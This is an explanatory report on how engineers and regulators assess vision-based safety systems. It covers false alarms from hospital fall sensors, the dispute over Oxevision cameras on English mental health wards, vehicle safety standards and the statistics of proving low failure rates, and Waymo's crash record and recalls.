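The monitored rooms had 38 beds. If all were full and each patient set off one false alarm a day, nurses would get 38 false alarms a day and one real alarm about every 20 days. The false alarm rate may be higher for a system that reacts to bending at the waist, as people do when putting on shoes. For one alarm in ten to be real, each patient could set off a false alarm only about once every 86 days.

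Frequent false alarms can make nurses stop responding, an effect called alarm fatigue. Balaguera and colleagues cite studies in which 80% to 99% of hospital monitor alarms were false or clinically insignificant. Fatigue can cancel out a gain in detection. If a sensitive system detects 99.7% of falls but nurses respond promptly to only 80% of its alerts, about 80% of falls get a prompt response. If a system with few false alarms detects 95% of falls and nurses respond promptly to 95% of its alerts, about 90% do.

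Alerts for leaving the bed are right far more often than alerts for falls, partly because patients leave their beds much more often than they fall. In Balaguera and colleagues' trial, 260 of 419 bed alerts (62%) matched a real attempt to get up. But most patients get up safely, so a correct alert does not mean that a nurse prevented a fall. Nurses in the trial also still had to deal with about seven alerts per patient-day.

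Nobody in the trial fell from bed, but the 91 patients used the pad for only 234 patient-days. At the ward's previous rate of 2.4 falls per 1,000 patient-days, 0.56 falls would be expected in that time, and the chance of seeing none was 57% even if the pad did nothing. At least one author was affiliated with MedicusTek, the pad's maker.

### Oxevision on mental health wards

Staff may also rely on a camera so heavily that they check on patients less often. Drivers make a similar mistake with driver assistance. The main dispute about such overreliance in healthcare concerns Oxevision, a system from the British company Oxehealth, now called LIO. Its bedroom camera takes spot readings of pulse and breathing and lets staff view live video. According to Bindmans, a law firm that represents campaigners against the system, hospitals can also set it to alert staff when a patient enters the bathroom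 or the camera's blind spot. About half of England's mental health trusts, the public bodies that run these hospitals, have used it.

A worked example shows how such a system can give false reassurance. Suppose staff look in on a patient every 15 minutes. If something goes wrong at a random moment, they find out after 7.5 minutes on average. Now add a camera that detects 80% of emergencies and brings help within a minute. If the checks continue, the average delay falls to

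0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 7.5 = 2.3 minutes

If staff trust the camera and check only once an hour, the average is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 30 = 6.8 minutes

The ward's overall figures would still be better than with no camera, but patients whose emergencies the camera misses would wait 30 minutes on average instead of 7.5.

Inquests show that checks fail on wards with Oxevision, although not necessarily because of it. *Is it safe?*, an investigation by the British newsletter Democracy for Sale, links the system to four deaths, including that of an 18-year-old woman in Essex in July 2022. The report issued after her inquest found that staff had missed critical checks, falsified observation records and failed to complete risk assessments. These failures of staff and management could also have happened on a ward without cameras.

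The Lampard Inquiry, a statutory public inquiry into more than 2,000 deaths under Essex mental health services between 2000 and 2023, has examined Oxevision in detail. Its *Transcript of Hearing 14 October 2025* refers to inquests into deaths in rooms where the system was in use. Campaigners told the inquiry that staff had relied too heavily on the system. BBC's *Trust admits 'possible' misuse of monitoring system* reports that an executive of the Essex trust accepted that misuse was possible, but said that training had improved and staff now actively sought consent.

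### Evidence on Oxevision's benefits

According to the charity Patient Safety Learning, the manufacturer of Oxevision says the system has played a critical role in preventing harm. *Vision-based patient monitoring systems (VBPMS) in mental health wards* (Odunlade, Pithouse and Hasler, 2022), guidance approved by a national forum of nurse directors, describes such systems as assistive tools that enhance patient safety.

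Two Oxford statisticians, Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, reviewed 45 papers for the Lampard Inquiry (2026) and concluded that the evidence gave "only limited and cautious support" for using the system on mental health wards. They knew of no randomised trial in that setting, though they thought one was possible. One study of two dementia wards reported fewer falls at night after installation, but Donnelly and Christodoulou gave it low weight because it had no control wards and compared periods of different lengths (12 and 22 months).

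One widely cited result is a 44% reduction in self-harm in bedrooms. On the wards that installed Oxevision, self-harm fell by only 22%, which was not statistically significant. The larger figure comes from comparison with control wards, where self-harm rose. If the rate on the Oxevision wards fell to 0.78 of its earlier level and the relative rate was 0.56, the rate on the control wards must have risen to about

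0.78 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 1.4

times its earlier level. Comparing with control wards is a sound method in principle, because it can remove changes that affect every ward. But nobody has explained the rise, and with so few wards it could be chance. Donnelly said that the same pattern across many wards would have made the 22% reduction much more impressive.

Oxehealth employees took part in that study. A journal also retracted a 2023 analysis because the authors had not declared their employment by the company as a conflict of interest. They had listed it as their affiliation, but the journal hid affiliations from its reviewers. The lead author disagreed with the retraction, and in 2026 the researchers published an extended version covering six trusts.

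### Do cameras replace in-person checks?

Trusts say Oxevision supplements in-person checks. In a procedure quoted in the Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026), one trust calls it a "safety net" between required observations. Another trust acknowledged an "ongoing need to guard against substitution for in-person observation".

However, the statisticians confirmed that financial savings from the system would most likely come from less one-to-one observation, according to Edwards's commentary on the hearing, *Mental health services in Essex*. In the dementia study, hours of enhanced observation fell by 71%, but the hospital changed its observation policy during the same period, so the camera may not have been the cause.

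Fewer checks are not always worse for patients. When Oxford Health, another trust, first tried the system, it noted that observations can disturb sleep and harm the relationship between patients and staff. But a check in person can also give staff a chance to talk to the patient, as well as confirm that they are breathing. Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026) quotes the mother of a patient who died in 2022 as saying that patients need someone to ask "Are you OK?" A camera can't replace that conversation, so the harm from dropping a check depends on what staff would have done during it.

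### Consent

A camera in a bedroom also intrudes on people who may be unable to leave. LIO's head of patient safety accepted at the inquiry that filming a patient 24 hours a day could be "a very significant invasion of privacy", according to Novara Media's *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts* (2026). In the SafelyYou study, relatives had to consent on behalf of residents, who could still refuse, and only about a third of residents took part. English trusts have followed very different rules.

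| Trust | Use of Oxevision | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| Essex Partnership | Bedrooms | Off unless the patient gives informed consent, under a 2026 policy |
| Oxford Health | 25 of 26 mental health wards | Off until the patient agrees; staff can override this if the patient lacks capacity |
| North East London | Seclusion rooms and places of safety for people in crisis | On by default |
| East London | Seclusion rooms | Not always sought; opting out needs clinicians' agreement |
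| South London and Maudsley | None since 2022 | Not sought |

Essex changed its policy after a patient known as Miss B complained to the health ombudsman. The ombudsman partly upheld her complaint, found that the trust's use of Oxevision had "exacerbated [Miss B's] anxiety and undermined her trust", and told the trust to pay her £925, according to *NHS trust criticised for remote patient monitoring*. A 2025 review of consent at the trust had offered only "limited assurance", according to a summary by the campaign group Stop Oxevision, *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026).

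Trusts that reviewed their own use of the system reached different conclusions. North East London's 2021 safety assessment found no high-level risks. Its 2025 review found too little evidence that the system achieved its aims, and little evidence that patients' consent was informed and free from coercion. The trust has since stopped using it on most wards. Oxford Health reported generally positive feedback from patients and staff, but also a need for more openness from the supplier. South London and Maudsley identified no problems and stopped using the system for unrelated reasons.

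NHS England, which oversees these trusts, wrote to them about such systems in September 2023. East London then reviewed its use of them and found it in line with its own rules. A minister told Parliament in January 2025 that NHS England had also commissioned a review of the evidence. According to *Whose job is it anyway?* (2026), by the campaign group Stop Oxevision, the group reviewed trusts' practice, and NHS England later followed up with trusts and referred ten of them to the Care Quality Commission, the regulator of English hospitals.

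Campaigners, bereaved families and the charity INQUEST want the Lampard Inquiry to recommend, before its final report, that Oxevision be removed. The chair, Baroness Lampard, said in July 2026 that she shared some of the concerns about technology on wards but had drawn no firm conclusions. She planned to decide on early recommendations after the October hearings.

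## How do engineers show that a vision system is safe enough?

Engineers show that a system is safe enough by writing an argument that links each hazard to a requirement and each requirement to evidence. This is harder for a vision system than for brakes or an airbag, because a detector can miss a person even when every part works as designed.

### Misses without a fault

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, deals with malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how easily a driver could keep control. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D. At level D, which might apply to steering that locks at speed, the target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one in 100 million hours. Engineers meet such targets by, for example, having two processors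 check each other's results. They look for software bugs by testing the code against its specification.

These methods would not have prevented the error in the opening example, where the detector gave a half-hidden pedestrian a score of 0.38 and discarded the detection because the threshold was 0.50. The camera worked, the code matched its specification, and a second processor would also have computed 0.38. Engineers also could not have tested the detector against a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, because nobody could write one.

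ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), fills this gap by addressing risk from "functional insufficiencies", which can lie in the specification or in the system's performance. The Cruise crash involved both, because the rule to pull over after a side collision was a poor specification and the system lost track of the woman under the car.

Under this standard, engineers list the conditions that could trigger a hazard, such as low sun or dark clothing, and test the system in each. They then improve the system or exclude the condition from its operational design domain. They also search for unlisted conditions, mainly by driving widely and varying the tests. The standard covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road, but not deliberate abuse.

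ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), gives guidance for machine learning, including how to choose metrics, thresholds and training data. It covers inadequate outputs from a model as well as systematic errors and random hardware errors. It also describes properties that engineers can use to support a safety claim, but ISO says the document does not focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, which nearly all current detectors use.

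UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, applies to the whole automated vehicle. It centres on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Some laws now require a safety case. The standard lists topics that the argument must address and calls for independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark. Developers must also keep checking the argument's assumptions after release. For example, a developer who assumes that cars rarely meet a person lying in the road has to count how often they do.

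### One requirement, from hazard to test

Suppose a developer wants to limit the risk that a driverless car hits a pedestrian at night. The figures in this example are invented, except for the human crash rate.

The developer starts with a safety goal. According to Waymo, human drivers in its service areas would have about 93 crashes that injure a pedestrian in 271 million miles, or one every 2.9 million miles. A developer that wants to be ten times as safe can accept one every 29 million miles. It might allot a little under a third of that risk to failures to detect pedestrians at night, which allows one such crash every 100 million miles.

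The developer next sets the detection range. At 50 km/h on a wet road, with a one-second delay and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 33 metres to stop. The developer requires detection by 40 metres, which leaves half a second to spare. A miss therefore becomes dangerous when it lasts half a second, or five frames in a row at ten frames a second.

To set a tolerable rate for these sustained misses, the developer needs to estimate how often the car meets a pedestrian and how often a miss injures someone. Suppose the car meets a pedestrian in its path at night once every 1,000 miles, or 100,000 times in 100 million miles, and that one sustained miss in ten causes an injury because otherwise the pedestrian steps clear or the car still stops in time. Ten sustained misses in those 100,000 encounters would then cause one injury on average, which is the whole allowance, so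 the limit is one sustained miss per 10,000 encounters.

The amount of data follows from a simple rule. If misses occur at random at a rate r, the chance of seeing none in n encounters is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is 3. After n encounters without a miss, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore

r ≤ 3 ÷ n

To show a sustained-miss rate below one in 10,000, the developer needs 30,000 night encounters without a sustained miss. If there is one miss, the developer needs about 47,000 encounters in total.

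| Step | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety goal | At most one injury in 100 million miles | Human crash records |
| Detection range | 40 metres at 50 km/h in the wet | Braking tests on a wet track |
| Sustained misses | At most 1 in 10,000 encounters | Records of how often encounters happen and how they end |
| Test data | 30,000 independent encounters with no sustained miss | Labelled night recordings, with results by age, clothing and weather |
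| After release | The same miss rate on the road | Logs of late detections and near misses |

At one encounter per 1,000 miles, 30,000 encounters take 30 million miles of driving. Children were 3% of the labelled pedestrians in the detector study by Li, Chen and colleagues. If they are also 3% of the pedestrians a car meets, showing the same for children would take a billion miles, because it would need 30,000 encounters with children alone.

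Adding a second sensor can reduce the testing needed if the two sensors' misses are independent. A camera and a lidar can then meet a limit of one miss in 10,000 with individual miss rates of one in 100, which takes 300 encounters to show. But misses are often correlated. If both sensors would miss one particular pedestrian in every 1,000, the combined miss rate is at least ten times the limit, and a test with 300 encounters has only a 26% chance of including such a person. Showing that the misses are independent can take as much data as the second sensor was meant to save.

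The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that the test encounters resemble those on the road. Suppose one real encounter in 1,000 involves someone lying down or crouching, the test set contains nobody in those postures, and the detector misses half of them. The detector could pass all 30,000 tests and still miss one pedestrian in 2,000, five times the limit. The 3/n rule does not account for this because it applies only when the test encounters come from the same population as those on the road.

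### The medical counterpart

ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, starts from harm to a person and covers normal use as well as faults. It therefore already applies to a camera that works as designed but displays a wrong pulse. Manufacturers identify how a hazard could lead to harm, then estimate how likely and how severe that harm would be.

Suppose a patient has a dangerously fast pulse on 2% of days, the camera shows a normal rate on 5% of those days, and the error delays treatment enough to cause harm in 1% of those cases. The risk is

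0.02 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 1 in 100,000 patient-days

which is about one case every nine years on a 30-bed ward. A trial can measure the camera's 5%. The 1% is much harder to estimate, because it depends on whether staff trust the display or also look at the patient.

The standard ranks ways to reduce a risk, with safer design first, protective measures such as software that withholds doubtful readings second, and warnings last. The caution on Oxehealth's label about pulses above 110 bpm is a warning, so it ranks as the weakest form of protection.

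BS/AAMI 34971 (2023), a guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, discusses problems such as unrepresentative data, bias between groups of patients, models that keep changing after release, and users who trust a device too much. It does not set an acceptable error rate, so manufacturers define their own criteria and can weigh the remaining risk against the benefit. A detector that misses one fall in ten may be worth having on a ward that previously had no detector, provided staff do not cut back their checks.

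### How many miles match a human driver?

The 3/n rule also applies to a whole vehicle. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives a US death rate of 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet must drive, without a single death,

3 ÷ (1.10 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 273 million miles

The argument comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND. Using an earlier death rate, they calculated a required distance of 275 million miles, which 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover. If one death occurs during testing, the distance required at today's death rate rises to 431 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.7 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier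 reads the RAND paper as an argument for measures other than side-by-side comparisons.

The required distance grows as human driving gets safer. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026. If that rate held all year, the required distance would be 303 million miles.

The mileage needed also depends on which human drivers serve as the benchmark. The national rate includes freeways and country roads, where robotaxis have done little of their driving, and it counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, uses records from four urban areas where Waymo operates and excludes freeways. Its counts give a rate of 2.2 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Against that benchmark,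 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough.

### Software updates

Strictly, those miles are evidence only about the software version that drove them. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets a new version every eight weeks, each version accumulates 32 million miles. Even if no one dies in those miles, the upper bound on that version's death rate is 9.4 per 100 million miles, more than eight times the national rate.

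Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, noting that dividing them would reduce statistical power and that recent software accounts for a growing share of the miles. These are fair points, but pooling can hide a bad update. For example, if a fleet has driven 250 million miles with 0.01 serious crashes per million miles, and an update raises the rate tenfold, the pooled rate after another 20 million miles would be only 0.017. That is still 92% below Waymo's human benchmark of 0.21.

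After an update, how much of the earlier evidence still applies depends on what changed. A new route planner doesn't invalidate the detector's test results, but retraining the detector can change its response to any image. Engineers can run the new detector on the 30,000 recorded encounters in far less time than it took to collect them. But if they keep choosing versions by their scores on the same recordings, those scores will overestimate how well the detector performs on new encounters, so they also need new recordings.

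### Replay, simulation and scenario tests

Replayed recordings are a good test of perception because the images are real, but they are a poor test of driving. If the new software brakes earlier than the old software did, the recording still shows the view from the car's original position, and other road users don't react to the change.

Simulation can repeat rare events thousands of times. If simulated pedestrians step into the road 1,000 times as often as real ones, 30,000 simulated miles contain as many encounters as 30 million real miles. Engineers correct for the difference by counting each simulated crash as a thousandth of a crash. The estimated crash rate is accurate only if they know how often real pedestrians step out.

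Waymo reconstructed in simulation fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The simulations covered only crashes that humans caused, so they leave out those that only software would cause, such as when a Cruise car moved again with a woman under it.

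Simulated images are also an uncertain test, because a network may detect artificial pedestrians more or less easily than real ones. Some simulations skip the images and give the planner a correct list of objects. This tests driving with perfect perception unless engineers add realistic errors to the list, as Piazzoni and colleagues did.

Scenario tests put a vehicle through chosen situations, in simulation or on a track. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used both methods to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The system showed only 6 of 14 driving competencies and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. These results can't be used to judge commercial robotaxis, but they show that outsiders can expose a weak system before it reaches public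 roads. Passing such a test would be weaker evidence than failing it, because 14 competencies cover few of the situations a car will meet and a developer can prepare for a known test.

### Waymo's crash record

Engineers can use less severe crashes as a proxy for fatal ones because less severe crashes happen often enough to give usable counts. Waymo uses them to compare its driverless cars with human drivers. By June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. The confidence intervals below apply the exact Poisson method to Waymo's counts and assume that the human benchmark has no uncertainty.

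| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97%) |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74–94%) |

The benchmark uses police-reported crashes on surface streets in the same areas, weighted toward the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo researchers describe the method in the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). For crashes with any injury, Waymo adjusts the benchmark by assuming that 32% are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

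Minor crashes are an imperfect proxy for serious ones. About 5.7% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers are serious, compared with 1.6% of Waymo's. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would predict about ten serious ones, but there were three. The same method could underestimate serious crashes for a car that avoids scrapes but sometimes fails to see a stopped lorry at high speed.

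Independent work also finds that Waymo's vehicles crash less often than human drivers, but by a smaller margin than Waymo reported. Teoh and colleagues reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only those crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco.

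How much safer a driverless car appears depends on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo expects human drivers to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes explains only part of the gap. Its weighting towards busy districts probably explains more, since Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area. Waymo's injury crash rate in the city was 90% below the human benchmark by its own method and 76% below by theirs, although the two comparisons use different periods and definitions.

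Empty cars also lower the number of injuries. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined crashes from all operators that caused an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. People were hurt in 28% of driverless-car crashes overall, 44% of crashes in which the driverless car was occupied, and 66% of crashes involving human drivers. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap between driverless cars and human drivers. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside and that airbag crashes fell about as much as injury crashes, which is a strong answer to the claim that empty cars explain most of the benefit.

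The main gap in the evidence is data on deaths. "No one has enough data to know anything about fatalities yet," the engineer Philip Koopman, principal author of UL 4600, said in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. Koopman thinks that will take a billion miles, and adds that most of Waymo's driving has been in fairly good conditions. Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to assess fatal crashes separately. Its vehicles have been involved in at least one fatal crash, in January 2025, when a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car.

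A rough calculation supports Koopman's figure. At the urban rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. Even if Waymo's true rate were half that, the chance of finding a statistically significant difference would be only about 20%. Over a billion miles, it would be about 85%. Waymo will reach that distance much sooner because its fleet has grown. When it gave about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it might need 20 years without a death just to match the average driver.

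Critics can also get the benchmark wrong. *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers* (Nessen, 2026) covered a report that Waymo had more deaths and injuries per mile than New York's for-hire cars. The researchers later retracted the analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data.

Beating the average driver is also a limited goal. Teoh and colleagues note that crash rates for human drivers include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that a lower crash rate does not make a system "safe". Waymo likewise says that its crash comparison does not establish whether the system is safe enough, and that it uses its safety case to decide this before releasing new software.

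### What crash totals reveal about perception

A crash total reflects the whole system, including the planner and the brakes, as well as other people's efforts to avoid a collision. If the cameras miss a pedestrian but lidar detects the person in time to prevent a crash, the total does not change. Waymo's record is therefore not evidence that its cameras, or another company's, would be safe on their own.

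Some types of crash reveal more about a car's vision than the total does, because a car that failed to see large objects would run into the back of other vehicles or hit fixed objects. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of rear-ending another vehicle was 91% below the human rate, though this figure is based on two crashes. Jang examined rear-end crashes from all operators that met the severity threshold and found that driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Driverless cars must therefore rarely fail to detect a vehicle straight ahead for long, or something else in the system must compensate when they do.

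There is less evidence about pedestrians and cyclists. The data from Teoh and colleagues included one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes, and the cyclist rate could have been anywhere from 0.38 to 3.69 times the human rate. Waymo's larger dataset shows a much clearer reduction, but it doesn't separate children from adults or night from day.

A total can also hide poor performance in rare conditions. Suppose 0.1% of Waymo's miles were in thick fog. At the average benchmark rate, human drivers would have about one injury crash in that distance. If Waymo's cars were ten times as dangerous as humans in fog, they would have about ten, but these would be included in the total of 183, and the overall reduction would still be 82%.

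### Aviation and vision-based landing

Aviation regulators have long accepted that testing alone cannot prove very low failure rates. On large airliners, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this by testing would take 3 billion flight hours, or one aircraft flying for about 340,000 years. Engineers instead combine backup systems with strict control of development, in which they trace each piece of software to a requirement.

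Engineers can't trace the weights of a neural network in this way. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean looked for a substitute in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020), using camera-based landing as an example. A network estimates from the camera image whether a runway is visible and where its corners are, and conventional software filters those estimates over time.

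EASA's approach, called learning assurance, handles data with much of the discipline that aviation applies to code. Engineers define the conditions of use, such as the range of approach angles, light and weather, and show that the training and test images cover them. They must also estimate how much worse the network will perform on new images, and verify the network again on the aircraft's own computer. EASA's 2024 guidance covers systems that assist a crew or work alongside one, but not systems that replace the crew.

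This puts the most effort into matching test data to real use, the weakest part of the pedestrian example. But landing is an easier problem than detecting pedestrians. Runways have published positions and dimensions, so the software can reject corners that don't fit the runway's known shape, and a pilot who doubts the guidance can usually climb away and try again. A car has no similar data on pedestrians to check against, and at 50 km/h on a wet road it must start braking 19 metres before it reaches one.

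## How do road-vehicle regulators assess and correct perception failures?

US regulators mostly deal with perception failures after vehicles are on the road. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the federal safety standards, and NHTSA acts later if a defect appears. In Europe and many other countries, a government authority must approve each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it (type approval).

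The US federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but none sets a minimum for how well an automated driving system must detect its surroundings. A company that fits such a system to an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals, as Waymo does with its Jaguars, does not need NHTSA's approval to run it without a driver. Some states do require a permit, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can restrict or suspend its permits.

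### Crash reports and what they leave out

NHTSA gets much of its information through the Standing General Order, which since June 2021 has required certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 driver assistance. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) analysed 1,493 reported crashes in which an automated driving system had been engaged in the previous 30 seconds. For each crash, NHTSA's analysts recorded the type, the location, the right of way and what the vehicle was doing beforehand.

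The automated vehicle was stationary in about 60% of the crashes that occurred with the system engaged. Most reports therefore describe another road user hitting a stopped vehicle, and they provide little evidence about what that vehicle could detect.

Forward impacts are more informative. With the system engaged, cars and other light vehicles hit a pedestrian or an animal in 19 crashes, and something in the combined category of stationary objects and "other" in another 102. But the published categories do not show whether a car that hit a gate, for example, did so because its sensors missed the gate, its software misjudged the distance, or its planner left too little room.

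The reports also omit errors that don't end in a crash, such as driving past a stopped school bus. They don't give the miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone. They also miss some crashes involving driver assistance. After investigating the two Ford crashes, the NTSB concluded that NHTSA's data were probably incomplete. Ford's cars did not transmit direct evidence of a crash, such as an airbag deployment, and manufacturers differed in how they learned about crashes.

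### The steps of a defect investigation

| Step | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | NHTSA collects incidents and questions the manufacturer | Waymo and school buses, October 2025 |
| Engineering analysis | NHTSA examines a suspected defect in more depth | Tesla in poor visibility, March 2026 |
| Product recall | The manufacturer reports a defect and corrects it | Waymo and school buses, December 2025 |
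| Recall query | NHTSA investigates whether the correction worked | Waymo and school buses, November 2026 |

A manufacturer can file a recall at any point, and many do so before NHTSA begins an engineering analysis. NHTSA can also order a recall, but it rarely has to.

The manufacturer writes the recall report, including the description of the defect. NHTSA publishes it and then requires eight quarterly progress reports and three annual ones. It reminded Waymo of this requirement in a June letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). NHTSA does not have to test or approve new software before the company installs it. Waymo owns all its cars and can update them without involving customers, so its December 2025 recall described a correction that every car already had.

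Waymo filed five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. The vehicle counts for the first three come from its filings with NHTSA. The November count comes from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), an article based on the recall documents. The Machine Record, a register of AI incidents, notes that a press report gave the June figure, 3,871, for November.

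| Filed | Problem | Vehicles | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software, November 2025 |
| May 2026 | Flooded roads | 3,791 | Interim limits on operation |
| June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software, June 2026 |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving; software still in development |
| November 2026 | Police directing traffic | 4,488 | Software, by 6 November 2026 |

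In each case, the car might have failed to see something, to understand it or to act on it. The flood recall, the simplest case, involved a failure to act. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, a car could detect the water and slow down without stopping.

### Stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and down its other side. NHTSA learned of the incident from the media and opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. In the opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency reasoned that earlier incidents were likely, given that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

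Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. After that update, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and make the car drive on to clear the road.

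On this account, the car detected the bus and stopped or began to stop for it, but misinterpreted the situation, so a better camera would not have helped. Waymo says the behaviour began with the August update.

Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it planned to file a recall for it. Waymo's safety board decided on 2 December to file one. The next day, NHTSA sent formal questions in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), and Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

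The violations continued, and the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. One, on 12 January, had a different cause from the one in the recall report. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

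The software stopped and requested human input, and a worker made the decisive error. In its preliminary account, the NTSB doesn't explain what caused the software's uncertainty or what the worker could see on the screen. If the image was poor, perception may still have contributed.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency will examine whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every car had the new software.

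The correction may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose 20 incidents happened in the nine weeks before the correction and 30 in the 30 school weeks afterwards. Then 60% of the incidents came after the correction, but the weekly rate fell by 55%, from 2.2 to 1. Outsiders can't calculate the real rates. NHTSA marked the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, but a violation can lead to a citation only if someone records it.

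### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of planned closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and filed a recall in June.

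The report on that recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), leaves the type of failure unclear. In Phoenix, the cars "did not recognize" the closure signs. Their cameras may have missed the signs, or the software may have detected them without identifying the ramp as closed. For the Bay Area, Waymo says the cars put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

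The correction covers both causes, so it doesn't settle the question. The new software is meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it may be in one. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the new software by 29 June.

Waymo recorded eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Rivers also describes a car that tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. The car probably detected the police vehicle, since it tried to pass, but did not recognise that the police were slowing traffic. For the other incidents, the public accounts do not show whether the cars failed to detect the closures or misjudged them.

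In mid-November, California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed the closed-lane recall on 19 November. It reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

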